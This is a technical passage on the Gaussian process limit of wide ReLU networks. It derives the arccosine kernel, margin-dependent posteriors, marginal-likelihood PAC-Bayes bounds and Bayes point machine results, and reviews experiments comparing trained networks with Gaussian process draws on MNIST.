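A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If its mean is zero everywhere, the process is determined by its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between its values at x and x′. When k(x, x) = 1 for every input, most draws take similar values at x and x′ if k(x, x′) is close to 1, and the two values are independent if k(x, x′) = 0. The choice of kernel therefore determines which functions we consider plausible before seeing any labels.

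To get such a process from a network, we rescale every input to length √d_0 and draw each entry of W_l independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²/d_(l−1), where σ is the prior scale of the weights. Dividing by d_(l−1), the number of inputs to layer l, stops the outputs from growing as the layers widen.

### One hidden layer

A two-layer network with one output computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(u_j(x))

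where u_j(x) is the value that enters hidden unit j and v_j is the weight from that unit to the output. Each u_j(x) is a sum of Gaussian weights times input coordinates, so it is exactly Gaussian, with variance σ². For two inputs at cosine t = x·x′/d_0, the covariance of u_j(x) and u_j(x′) is σ²t.

Different hidden units use different weights, so f(x) is a sum of d_1 independent terms with the same distribution. Each term has mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/d_1. By the central limit theorem, the sum tends to a Gaussian as d_1 grows. The same theorem applied to the vector of outputs at several inputs makes them jointly Gaussian, with covariance

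σ² E[φ(u(x)) φ(u(x′))]

The argument is essentially due to Radford Neal, in 1994. For ReLU, the expectation has a closed form, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. If u(x) and u(x′) have variance 1 and correlation t, it equals h(t)/2, where

h(t) = (1/π) [√(1 − t²) + t (π − arccos t)]

The function h takes the values h(1) = 1 for identical inputs, h(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.32 for orthogonal inputs, and h(−1) = 0 for opposite inputs. ReLU halves the mean square, so the kernel of the two-layer network is σ⁴h(t)/2.

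### Adding layers

In a deeper network, the second-layer units all receive the same inputs, so at finite width they are not independent. If we fix the first-layer weights, the second-layer units are independent Gaussians whose covariance for two inputs x and x′ is σ² times the average of φ(u_j(x)) φ(u_j(x′)) over the d_1 first-layer units. As d_1 grows, this average converges to its expectation by the law of large numbers, whichever weights we drew. In the limit, the second-layer units are therefore independent Gaussians with a known covariance, as the first-layer units were, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

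Each hidden layer applies h to the correlation and multiplies the variance by σ²/2. With L layers of weights, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ^(2L) × 2^(−(L−1)) × h(h(… h(t) …))

with h applied L − 1 times. This is the NN–GP correspondence for ReLU networks, and the nested function is the compositional arccosine kernel. Because h(t) is larger than t for every t below 1, depth makes inputs look more alike. Two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.68 after four.

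Farhang and colleagues omit the factor 2^(−(L−1)) from the kernel, although they define the network with plain ReLU. Bernstein removes it correctly by using the activation √2 max(0, t). At a fixed depth, the two conventions differ only by a constant. For plain ReLU, every normalised margin in the formulas below needs an extra factor of 2^((L−1)/2), which is 4 for a five-layer network. The rest of this section uses the √2 convention unless it mentions plain ReLU.

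### Fitting the training points

Now keep only the random functions with f(x_i) = γy_i at every training point, where y_i is +1 or −1. Every training point then has margin γ. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, computed with σ = 1, let k_x be the vector of kernel values between a test input x and the training inputs, and let Y be the vector of labels. The standard formula for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another gives f(x) a Gaussian distribution with

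mean γC_1, where C_1 = k_xᵀ K⁻¹ Y

variance σ^(2L) C_2, where C_2 = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ K⁻¹ k_x

The prior scale cancels from the mean because it multiplies k_x and K equally. The margin does not enter the variance, because the conditional variance of a Gaussian does not depend on the observed values. Neither C_1 nor C_2 depends on γ or σ. Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021), in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, accordingly write the predicted label as the sign of

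C_1 + (σ^L/γ) × √C_2 × ξ

where ξ is a standard Gaussian random number. The first term is a signal that all draws share, and the second is noise that differs between draws. Only the ratio γ/σ^L determines their relative size.

As a function of x, C_1 is the kernel interpolator of the labels. A kernel defines a space of functions Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), in which the squared norm of a function is Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j). Many functions in this space pass through the labels, and C_1 is the one with the smallest norm. Bernstein shows that the norm limits how fast a function can change, since

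|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ × √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

A small norm therefore forces similar predictions for inputs that the kernel treats as similar.

C_2 is small when the training inputs largely determine the value at x, and it equals k(x, x) when they have no correlation with x. If the labels come from a function g in the kernel's space, C_2 also bounds the interpolator's error at x, which is at most √C_2 times √(‖g‖² − ‖C_1‖²), where ‖C_1‖ is the norm of the interpolator. This bound is therefore loosest where the draws vary most.

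As γ/σ^L tends to infinity, the noise vanishes and f/γ converges to C_1. In Bernstein's words, the posterior "concentrates" on the kernel interpolator, so almost every draw gives the same classifier.

### Why γ/σ^L is the scaled Frobenius margin

The ratio ‖W_l‖_F/√d_l was close to 1 for the random Gaussian layers considered earlier, and it is close to σ when the prior scale is σ. It typically deviates from σ by 0.07% for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and by about 2% for a single output with 1,000 inputs. The product of the ratios over the L layers is therefore close to σ^L, so with inputs of length √d_0, the scaled Frobenius margin of a typical draw is about γ/σ^L.

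Bernstein's own definition divides by the square root of each matrix's smaller dimension instead of √d_l. This gives the root-mean-square singular value, which is 1.6σ instead of σ for a first layer with 784 inputs and 2,048 units. At a fixed architecture, the difference is again only a constant factor.

The spectral complexity S does not match the model in this way. For random Gaussian layers with zero reference matrices, S grows in proportion to the width, so the margin divided by S tends to zero as the network widens, even if γ/σ^L and the distribution of predictions stay the same.

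### An example with one training point

As an example, suppose a two-layer network has one training input x_1 with label +1. The test input has cosine 0.8 with x_1, so their kernel value is h(0.8) = 0.827. With one training point, C_1 is this kernel value, and √C_2 = √(1 − 0.827²) = 0.562. A draw gives the test input the label +1 with probability Φ(1.47 γ/σ^L), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

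The last column of the table adds a second training input, with label −1, orthogonal to x_1. The test input lies in the plane of the two training inputs and has cosine 0.6 with the new one. It is now close to both classes, and C_1 falls to 0.219 while √C_2 falls to 0.353.

| Normalised margin γ/σ^L | Probability of +1, one training point | Probability of +1, two training points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
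| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | above 0.999 | 0.97 |

At a normalised margin of 0.1, the sign of a draw is almost random, even near a training point. A random network's outputs typically have size σ^L, so requiring an output of 0.1σ^L at x_1 keeps the function unusually close to zero there, and it can easily change sign nearby. By contrast, among random networks required only to have the correct sign at x_1, 81% give the test input the same sign. With plain ReLU the noise is smaller by a factor of √2, and the probabilities in the second column at margins 0.1 and 1 become 0.58 and 0.98.

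Averaging also reduces the noise. The mean output of m independent draws has the same signal γC_1, but its variance is σ^(2L)C_2/m. It therefore behaves like one draw with a normalised margin √m times as large. In the example, the average of 100 draws at a margin of 0.1 gives the label +1 with probability 0.93, the same as one draw at a margin of 1. Farhang and colleagues consider this equivalence the model's central prediction because they can test it on ensembles of trained networks.

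A larger margin only makes a draw more likely to agree with the kernel interpolator, which may be wrong. If the true label of the test input were −1, increasing the margin from 0.1 to 1 would raise the chance of an error from 56% to 93%. With two classes, a draw misclassifies an input with label y with probability Φ(−y (γ/σ^L) C_1/√C_2), and the expected test error is the average of this probability over new inputs. This error falls as the margin grows if the interpolator is right on most inputs, particularly those where C_1 is large compared with √C_2. If the training labels are random and the two classes are balanced, C_1 is independent of the new labels, and the expected error is one half for every γ. The model therefore allows accuracy to rise with the margin on true labels, and also allows a network to have a large margin on random labels but classify new images at chance.

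### What the model assumes

The derivation first takes the width to infinity, with the number of training points and the normalised margin fixed, and then lets the margin grow. As shown below, the result changes if the margin grows together with the width.

The model also describes a typical draw. A Gaussian process can fit almost any labels, so functions like the attacked twin are possible but extremely rare draws. In a two-class version of the attack, a function must fit 500 true labels and 1,000 further random ones. If draws that fit the 500 labels assigned each of the other images to either class independently and with equal probability, the chance of matching all 1,000 would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Real draws are correlated between similar images, which changes the number, but the chance would still be tiny. Training on the attack set finds such a function anyway, which the model does not cover.

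Treating a trained network as a draw from the posterior is an analogy, since gradient descent does not draw networks at random. Matched pairs of sampled and trained networks differed in accuracy at some widths, which is evidence that the analogy is imperfect. The model also sets every training output to exactly ±γ. This assumption suits the squared loss in the experiments of Farhang and colleagues better than cross-entropy, which leaves different points with different margins.

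Finally, the kernel depends on the architecture and not on the data, so the model leaves out feature learning, in which hidden layers adapt to the task. It therefore cannot represent an advantage like the one the regularised network had over fixed-kernel classifiers on the task Wei and colleagues designed.

### Finite width

The output of a random network of practical width is only approximately Gaussian. With the earlier layers fixed, the output at a single input is exactly Gaussian, with variance σ² times the average of φ² over the last hidden layer. For one hidden layer of d ReLU units, the relative standard deviation of this variance across draws of the hidden weights is √(5/d), or about 7% at d = 1,000.

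Proved guarantees must also cover many inputs at once. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) compares the known convergence rates in the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square gap between network outputs and Gaussian process values when the two are paired as closely as possible. For networks of any depth with activation functions such as ReLU, this distance on a finite set of inputs is at most a constant divided by √d. The rate improves to 1/d if the kernel matrix of the inputs is invertible.

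The constants depend on the inputs and can be very large if the kernel matrix has a tiny positive eigenvalue, as happens with nearly identical images. Wiederhold and colleagues show that, for one hidden layer and under a condition on these eigenvalues, the total error is of order √(n/d), so the bound is informative only if the width d exceeds the number of inputs n. Polynomial activations meet the condition on suitable grids of inputs, but ReLU does not, because the rank of its kernel matrix keeps growing with the number of inputs.

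Measuring the error per input removes the growth with n and gives a bound that holds over all inputs in a bounded region. This bound shrinks like 1/√d but covers only networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations. For ReLU, the best comparable rate in the paper's table applies to inputs on a sphere and is d to a power just short of −1/(8d_0 − 2). For images of 784 pixels, a tenfold increase in width would reduce this bound by only 0.04%. This slow rate probably reflects the proof more than the networks' actual behaviour.

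Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, replaces Gaussian weights with independent weights from a broad family of distributions, while keeping Gaussian biases. The error is again of order 1/√d, with explicit constants. The bound for a single input includes the factor 7 × 2^(4H+16), where H is the number of hidden layers. This factor exceeds 7 million even for H = 1. The network still converges if H grows with the width no faster than the cube root of log₂ d, which is about 2.7 at a width of one million. For Gaussian weights, ReLU and a single input, Celli proves a much better bound, of order √(H/d), so the depth may grow almost as fast as the width.

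### Margins that grow with the width

If hidden features keep their typical random values, the normalised margin cannot exceed √d. The last layer is a row of weights of length about σ, and it multiplies a vector of hidden values of length about σ^(L−1)√d, so the output is at most σ^L√d. Reaching a margin this large therefore requires unusual weights.

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study this regime using large-deviation theory, which estimates the probability of rare events. They divide the outputs by √d and call the resulting vector h. The probability that a random network produces h is roughly exp(−d × cost), where

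cost(h) = minimum over κ of [½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + I(κ)]

Here κ is a possible kernel matrix for the last hidden layer, and I(κ) measures how rare it is for random weights to produce it. I(κ) is zero at the usual kernel of the NN–GP correspondence. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would have only the first term. In a network, the kernel can also change, which adds I(κ) but can reduce the first term.

For a two-layer network without biases and a single training point, we can solve this minimisation numerically. At a width of 1,000 and a normalised margin of 1, the best kernel value at the training input is 0.25% above its usual value. It is 20% above the usual value at a margin of 10, and 2.1 times the usual value at a margin of 32, which is about √1,000.

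More training points lower the margin at which the kernel starts to change. With the usual kernel, the first term of the cost is (γ/σ^L)² YᵀK⁻¹Y/(2d), where YᵀK⁻¹Y is the squared norm of the kernel interpolator. This squared norm is at least 1, and it would equal n if the training inputs were uncorrelated under the kernel. With 1,000 such inputs and a width of 2,048, the first term reaches ½ at a normalised margin of only 1.4. Real images are strongly correlated, so their threshold could be quite different.

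Papagiannouli and colleagues then condition on data, using a squared loss multiplied by the width. They prove that the most probable kernel minimises I(κ) + ½ Yᵀ(κ + 1)⁻¹Y, where 1 is the identity matrix and κ is restricted to the training inputs. Unless all labels are zero, the minimiser differs from the usual kernel. The hidden features depend on the labels even at infinite width, and the draws no longer concentrate on the interpolator of the original kernel. In their experiments, which use one hidden layer, the theory accurately describes networks of moderate width.

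These results rest on theorems about rare events in random networks. The original theorems excluded ReLU, but *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) extended them to activation functions that grow at most linearly, for finite sets of inputs. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) covers the whole output function on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

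The fixed-kernel model does not cover the five-layer network of width 5,000 that Farhang and colleagues trained to a margin of 100 on random labels. Each of the network's output units has a weight vector of length 1. With plain ReLU and random weights in the earlier layers, the last hidden vector would have a length of about √(5,000/16), or 18, so the outputs could not exceed about 18. To reach 100, training must have moved the hidden layers far from what random weights typically produce.

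## Risk bounds from a Gaussian process prior

The Gaussian process model predicts how a typical wide network behaves, but by itself it does not bound the test error. PAC-Bayes can provide a bound, because the architecture gives a prior that does not depend on the labels. The PAC-Bayes proofs described earlier place the prior on the weights. Placing it on functions instead gives much smaller bounds, which again depend on a margin.

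### From weights to functions

A network's test error depends only on the function it computes, and many weight settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, changes no prediction, and there are 1,000! possible orders. A posterior concentrated on one order makes the same predictions as a posterior spread evenly over all of them, but its divergence from a Gaussian prior is larger by ln(1,000!), or about 5,900. With a few thousand training points, this difference alone could make a bound useless.

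Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove that the divergence between any two distributions over weights is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions over functions that they induce. The proof groups the weight settings by the function they compute and applies Jensen's inequality within each group. A PAC-Bayes bound over functions is therefore never worse than the same bound over weights.

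Reordering hidden units accounts for only a little of this redundancy. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) reviews a 1988 attempt to bound the divergence by counting these orderings. A 1,000 × 1,000 layer of 32-bit weights has about e^22,000,000 settings, and 1,000 units can be ordered in about e^5,900 ways. Accounting for the orderings therefore reduces the exponent by only 5,900, and the remaining exponent grows with the width. The NN–GP correspondence avoids this problem because the distribution over functions converges as the layers widen.

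Conditioning the Gaussian process prior on the training labels keeps only the functions with the correct sign at all n training inputs. The probability that a random draw from the prior is one of these functions is P_Y, called the orthant probability. The n training outputs of a draw form a Gaussian vector with covariance σ^(2L)K, and the labels correspond to one of the 2^n orthants, the regions in which every coordinate has a fixed sign. The prior scale σ stretches the vector without changing any sign, so P_Y does not depend on σ.

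On the functions that remain after conditioning, the conditioned prior has the original density multiplied by 1/P_Y, so its divergence from the original prior is exactly ln(1/P_Y). Bernstein makes this precise for functions with values at many inputs by drawing the n training outputs first and the other values afterwards. The second step is the same whether or not the prior is conditioned on the labels, so it adds nothing to the divergence.

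The condition has to be on the signs of the training outputs. The earlier derivation fixed every output at exactly γy_i, which has probability zero under the prior, so the divergence would be infinite.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

A PAC-Bayes theorem by Langford and Seeger becomes simple when the posterior makes no training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the conditioned prior satisfies

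average test error ≤ 1 − exp( −(ln(1/P_Y) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1) )

If n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and P_Y = 2^(−100), the right-hand side is 7.8%. It is always below 1, but for two equally common classes, a bound above one half does not guarantee better performance than random guessing.

Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version for individual functions. For all but a share δ of training sets, all but a share δ′ of the surviving functions satisfy

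−ln(1 − test error) < (ln(1/P_Y) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′))/(n − 1)

With δ′ = 0.01, the 7.8% in the example becomes 8.2%. They call this the marginal-likelihood bound, after the Bayesian name for P_Y.

A function with test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n. Averaged over training sets, the functions that fit the examples but have error above ε therefore have total prior probability below (1 − ε)^n. By Markov's inequality, this total is at most (1 − ε)^n/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. All the functions that fit have total prior probability P_Y, so those with error above ε make up at most a fraction (1 − ε)^n/(δP_Y) of it. Setting this fraction equal to δ′ and solving for ε gives almost the stated bound. The argument needs ε to be fixed in advance, but P_Y is known only once the labels are. A lemma by McAllester solves this problem and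 adds the ln n term.

Unlike a uniform bound, this one tolerates functions like the attacked twin, provided that they are a small share of the survivors.

The orthant probability also has a direct link to prediction. Reveal the training labels one at a time, and let p_i be the probability that a function drawn to fit the first i − 1 labels gets the i-th one wrong. Then P_Y is the product of the factors 1 − p_i, so

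ln(1/P_Y) = Σ_i −ln(1 − p_i)

For small p_i, each term is close to p_i, so the main term of the bound, ln(1/P_Y)/n, is roughly the average error along the learning curve, including the early part where the classifier has seen few examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis use this identity to show how tight the bound is for large n. If the error falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the error by a constant factor. Under a further condition on how much the p_i vary, that factor is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when the error falls like 1/√n.

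Random labels are very unlikely to give a small bound, whatever the kernel. The orthant probabilities P_Y of the 2^n possible labellings sum to 1, so their average is 2^(−n). By Markov's inequality, at most one labelling in a thousand has a P_Y above 1,000 times this average. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound for every other labelling is at least 50%.

Bernstein and Yue describe two extremes. If the kernel treats all training inputs as uncorrelated, P_Y equals 2^(−n) for every labelling, so fitting the labels is only memorisation. If inputs have correlation 1 within a class and −1 between classes, P_Y is one half for any n. The ReLU kernel cannot reach the second extreme because h(t) is never negative, so its P_Y is at most one quarter when both labels occur. At one quarter, ln(1/P_Y) is still only ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the bound with 1,000 examples would be 1.4%.

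### A closed form and the kernel margin

Computing P_Y requires an integral over n dimensions. Bernstein and Yue derive a formula that avoids it. They compare the Gaussian with covariance K to an isotropic one, whose coordinates are independent and equally spread, and choose the spread so that the two covariances have the same determinant. The isotropic Gaussian gives each orthant probability 2^(−n). Hence P_Y is 2^(−n) times the average of a correction factor, which is an exponential of a quadratic expression in the training outputs. Jensen's inequality moves the average into the exponent, where they can calculate it exactly. Writing |K| for the determinant of K and tr K⁻¹ for the sum of the diagonal entries of its inverse, the result is

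ln(1/P_Y) ≤ A = n(ln 2 − ½) + |K|^(1/n) × [ (½ − 1/π) tr K⁻¹ + (1/π) YᵀK⁻¹Y ]

Their final theorem rounds the first term up to n/5. Bernstein and colleagues keep the exact term and identify A as the divergence of a second posterior from the prior. This posterior draws the training outputs from the isotropic Gaussian restricted to the correct signs, then completes the function as before. It is easy to sample, and the PAC-Bayes bound holds for it with A in place of ln(1/P_Y).

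The last term of A contains a margin. The kernel interpolator C_1 passes through the labels, which are ±1, so its margin is exactly 1 on every training point. Its squared norm in the kernel's function space is YᵀK⁻¹Y. Dividing the margin by the norm gives a normalised margin of

1/√(YᵀK⁻¹Y)

For the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the interpolator is w·x and its margin is 1/‖w‖, as in a support vector machine. The data and the kernel fix the interpolator's margin, and multiplying all the labels by γ leaves it unchanged, whereas the experimenter can choose γ/σ^L freely.

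In an example with two training points whose kernel correlation is 0.8, the matrix K has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, so its determinant is 0.36 and YᵀK⁻¹Y is (2 − 1.6 y_1 y_2)/0.36. For two points the orthant probability has an exact formula, and here it equals 1/4 + y_1 y_2 arcsin(0.8)/(2π).

| | Equal labels | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm YᵀK⁻¹Y | 1.11 | 10 |
| Normalised margin of the interpolator | 0.95 | 0.32 |
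| Orthant probability P_Y | 0.398 | 0.102 |
| ln(1/P_Y) | 0.92 | 2.28 |
| Closed form A | 1.20 | 2.90 |

With opposite labels, the interpolator must change by 2 between two inputs that the kernel treats as similar. Their kernel distance is √(2 − 1.6) = 0.63, so the norm must be at least 2/0.63 = √10 = 3.16. Random functions seldom change that fast, so P_Y is also small. Given that the first label is +1, a draw from the prior gives the second input the same sign with probability about 0.8, so a matching second label adds only 0.23 to ln(1/P_Y), while an opposite one adds 1.59.

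For fixed inputs, A depends on the labels only through YᵀK⁻¹Y, so a labelling with a larger normalised margin always has a smaller A. Comparing A across different inputs or kernels is less simple because the determinant and the trace also change.

A uniform bound by Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) depends on the same margin. For the interpolator, it is 4√(YᵀK⁻¹Y/n) plus a term for the failure probability. The first term equals 4 divided by the product of √n and the normalised margin. The bound is vacuous unless the squared norm YᵀK⁻¹Y is below n/16. For uncorrelated inputs the squared norm equals n, so the first term is 4, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound on the average error of the draws is close to one half.

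Unlike the orthant probability, the closed form can never give a bound on average error below 31%, however much data there is and however well the kernel suits it. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, |K|^(1/n) × tr K⁻¹ is at least n, so A is at least n(ln 2 − 1/π), or about 0.375n, which gives the 31%. This limit comes from the isotropic posterior, which draws the training outputs independently even though, under the kernel, similar inputs tend to have similar outputs.

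### Majority votes and the Bayes point machine

So far the bounds concern random functions, but an engineer usually wants one classifier. A set of functions that fit the training data offers three ways to classify a new input:

- **Gibbs classifier:** draw one function at random and take its sign. PAC-Bayes theory bounds its average error.
- **Bayes classifier:** take the majority vote of all the functions.
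- **Average classifier:** average the functions' outputs and take the sign of the average.

The majority vote usually does better than a randomly chosen function because it cancels errors that differ between functions. If 60% of the functions are right on each input, a randomly chosen one is wrong 40% of the time, but the vote is never wrong. A Bayes point machine approximates the vote with a single classifier, which avoids storing and running the whole collection.

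Bernstein and colleagues show that the kernel interpolator is one. With σ = 1, the value of a draw at a test input x is

f(x) = k_xᵀK⁻¹Υ + √C_2 × ξ

where Υ is the vector of training outputs and ξ is a standard Gaussian random number. Averaging removes ξ and replaces Υ by its mean, so the average classifier is the sign of a kernel interpolator of the mean outputs. In the isotropic posterior, every mean output is the same positive number times the label. Its average classifier is therefore the sign of C_1, the interpolator of the ±1 labels.

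The average and the majority vote agree when at least half of the draws have the same sign as their mean. If every training output is fixed at γy_i, f(x) is Gaussian and symmetric about its mean, so the interpolator matches the majority vote exactly. If only the signs are fixed, the training outputs have a longer tail on one side, so the match is approximate. The match should be close when many training points contribute to the prediction, because a sum of many such terms is nearly symmetric.

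A guarantee must also cover the bad cases, so Bernstein and colleagues use Caplin and Nalebuff's weighted form of Grünbaum's inequality, a result from geometry. It applies to log-concave densities, which include Gaussians restricted to convex regions. If a plane cuts the space in two, the side containing the mean holds at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the probability. The bound can't be improved, because exactly 1/e of an exponential distribution lies above its mean.

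The application takes three steps:

1. The formula for f(x) is linear in Υ and ξ. Υ lies in an orthant and ξ can be any number, so together they fill a convex region, on which their density is log-concave.
2. For a given x, the combinations with f(x) = 0 form a plane. By the inequality, at least 1/e of the draws have the same sign at x as the average.
3. If the average classifier is wrong at x, at least 1/e of the draws are wrong there too. Averaging over test inputs, its error is at most e times the average error of the draws.

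By the same reasoning, the majority vote's error is at most twice the average error of the draws, since at least half of the draws must be wrong whenever the vote is.

### What the theorem covers

Every bound that follows has the form

test error ≤ factor × [1 − exp( −(complexity + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1) )]

| Classifier | Complexity | Factor | Floor of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random function with the correct training signs (average error) | ln(1/P_Y) | 1 | none |
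| Random function from the isotropic posterior (average error) | A | 1 | 31% |
| Kernel interpolator of the mean outputs | ln(1/P_Y) | e | none |
| Kernel interpolator of the ±1 labels | A | e | 85% |

The third row has the better guarantee for a single classifier, but Bernstein and colleagues consider the mean outputs intractable to compute. They note that fitting them would amount to relabelling the data with the prior's expectations before training. This resembles self-distillation, in which engineers retrain a network on its own predictions, often with better results. The interpolator in the fourth row is easy to compute, but its bound stays at or above 85% however much data is used.

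The fourth row also covers infinitely wide ReLU networks as γ/σ^L tends to infinity, since almost every draw then classifies like C_1. The bound depends only on the kernel and the training data, so it contains neither γ nor σ.

At a finite margin, the expected error of a draw is at most the interpolator's error plus the probability, averaged over test inputs, that the draw and the interpolator disagree. A larger margin reduces only this probability.

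These bounds apply to a network trained by gradient descent only to the extent that training resembles sampling from the conditioned prior.

### The size of the bounds on images

Bernstein and colleagues compared the bounds on the task of classifying MNIST digits as even or odd, using the kernel of a seven-layer ReLU network. The bound on the average error of the isotropic posterior was non-vacuous. The interpolator's bound was e times as large and vacuous, but it was still nearly ten times smaller than the Rademacher bound, even though they left the failure-probability term out of the Rademacher bound.

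They also measured the actual errors, using 100,000 draws from the isotropic posterior. The interpolator and the majority vote had almost identical errors, both well below the average error of a single draw. The bounds therefore rank the classifiers in the wrong order, because the interpolator's bound is higher than that of a random draw. Bernstein describes it as an open problem to prove that the average classifier does substantially better than a random draw.

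One possible route starts from the C-bound of Lacasse and colleagues. Let α_G be the average, over inputs, of the squared mean vote, where each function votes +1 or −1. Then

error of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2 × average error)²/α_G

If the average error is 40% and α_G is 0.05, the vote errs on at most 20% of inputs. Adding the share of inputs on which the interpolator and the vote disagree gives a bound on the interpolator's error, which Bernstein and colleagues did not evaluate on data. They conclude that choosing an architecture by maximising P_Y minimises a loose bound on that error. The functions in a good collection should have a low average error but also disagree with one another on individual inputs.

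Bernstein and Yue evaluated the bound using ln(1/P_Y) itself on three tasks made from MNIST: zeros against ones, even against odd digits, and random labels. The bound was well above the test error of trained networks but increased with task difficulty, and on random labels it exceeded the error rate of random guessing. They estimated P_Y by averaging the correction factor over 10,000 random samples. By Jensen's inequality, the resulting estimate of ln(1/P_Y) is too high on average, so sampling error tends to loosen the bound rather than invalidate it.

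Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound much more widely, on 19 architectures and five image data sets with the classes merged into two. They estimated P_Y with expectation propagation, an approximate method of integration whose error they could not bound. The resulting bounds rose with the share of corrupted labels and mostly ranked the data sets correctly. In one test on 1,000 images, they also predicted that a convolutional network would do best with average pooling, next best with maximum pooling and worst without pooling (pooling merges the values of neighbouring positions). The computation grows like n³, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples.

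This is the bound that Zhang and Louis contrasted with the fragile weight-based measures. It ignores the optimiser, and because it uses the fixed kernel of infinitely wide networks, it also ignores layer widths and feature learning. The large-deviation results of Papagiannouli and colleagues suggest that the fixed kernel matters most when the labels are very unlikely under it. The Gaussian process may then understate a finite network's probability of fitting the data.

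*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a small PAC-Bayes bound shows that a network generalises well but doesn't explain why, because the bound can be small only if the prior already favours good predictors. The objection is strongest against priors fitted to part of the data. The paper notes that in 13 of 14 published cases with such priors, testing the network on held-out data gave a better guarantee.

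The Gaussian process prior uses no labels, so a small bound means that random networks with this architecture are far more likely than chance to label images much as people do. But by the learning-curve identity, ln(1/P_Y) is small exactly when functions that fit some of the training labels also predict the rest. The bound converts that success into a guarantee for new inputs and does not explain why the kernel suits photographs and handwritten digits.

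## Tests of the Gaussian process account on finite networks

Under the Gaussian process model, averaging m networks with a small margin should help as much as training one network to a margin √m times as large. Experimenters can check this without computing a bound. The model also assumes that training finds each function about as often as random sampling would, and experimenters have tested this assumption separately.

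### Averaging networks with small margins

Farhang and colleagues tested the averaging prediction on five-layer ReLU networks of width 2,048. They trained every network on the same 1,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd, fixed the weight norms with their recipe, and chose target margins between 0.001 and 10. They used full-batch training, so the networks differed only because of their random initial weights. To classify a test image, they took the sign of the networks' average output, then did the same with draws from the Gaussian process.

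Test accuracy rose with the target margin and with the number of networks averaged. The curves had nearly the same shape as those for the Gaussian process. A single network with a large margin was as accurate as the average of many networks with small margins.

The test supports the split into signal and noise better than it supports the particular kernel. The Nero optimiser keeps the sum of each unit's incoming weights at zero, which removes the average of the incoming values at every layer. For random weights with this property, two inputs with mean zero and cosine 0.8 have a correlation of about 0.54 after four hidden layers, compared with 0.88 under the arccosine kernel used for the Gaussian process draws. The two sets of curves look alike despite this difference between the kernels.

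Gradient descent could also produce this pattern without behaving like random sampling. Suppose a very wide network starts from the random function f_0 and its features barely change during training with a squared loss. It ends at

f(x) = f_0(x) + k_xᵀK⁻¹(γY − f_0(X))

where K and k_x now come from the neural tangent kernel and f_0(X) lists the starting outputs on the training points. The term with the labels grows in proportion to γ, while the terms with f_0 don't depend on γ and average to zero over random starts. So this model also predicts that m networks behave like one with √m times the margin, and the ensemble test can't distinguish the two explanations.

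Bernstein and colleagues compared one large-margin network with the majority vote of 501 others. All were seven-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000, again trained on even and odd digits. Each of the 501 had its own random targets, with the correct sign on every training image and sizes drawn from the isotropic posterior described in the previous section. These targets have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They trained the large-margin network to output +100 or −100.

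The test error of the large-margin network closely matched that of the majority vote, and both were lower than the average error of the small-margin networks. The large-margin network's error also closely matched that of the kernel interpolator. A finite network with a large margin therefore seems to approximate the vote of many small-margin networks, as the theory predicts for infinite width.

Equal test errors do not show that the classifiers make the same predictions, since two classifiers that each get 4% of images wrong may disagree on up to 8%. The target of 100 also lies outside the range where the fixed-kernel derivation applies. By the earlier argument about the length of the last hidden vector, the outputs could not exceed about 4 with plain ReLU and random hidden layers. If training brought them near 100, it must have changed those layers substantially. In that case, concentration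 under a fixed kernel cannot explain the close match with the interpolator.

### How often training finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds functions in proportion to their probability under the prior conditioned on the training data. They defined a function by its labels on a small test set, usually 100 images. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopped each at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling appeared. For comparison, they drew functions from the Gaussian process conditioned on the same training data.

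The main experiment used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a squared loss and 10,000 MNIST images split into even and odd digits. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 test images, yet a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. For these labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. 913 labellings appeared under both methods, and they made up 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process.

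This agreement is less informative than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to a product of 100 factors, each set by the error rate on one image. The correlation over hundreds of functions therefore mainly shows that the two methods have similar error rates on each image, which is still a much more detailed match than equal average accuracy.

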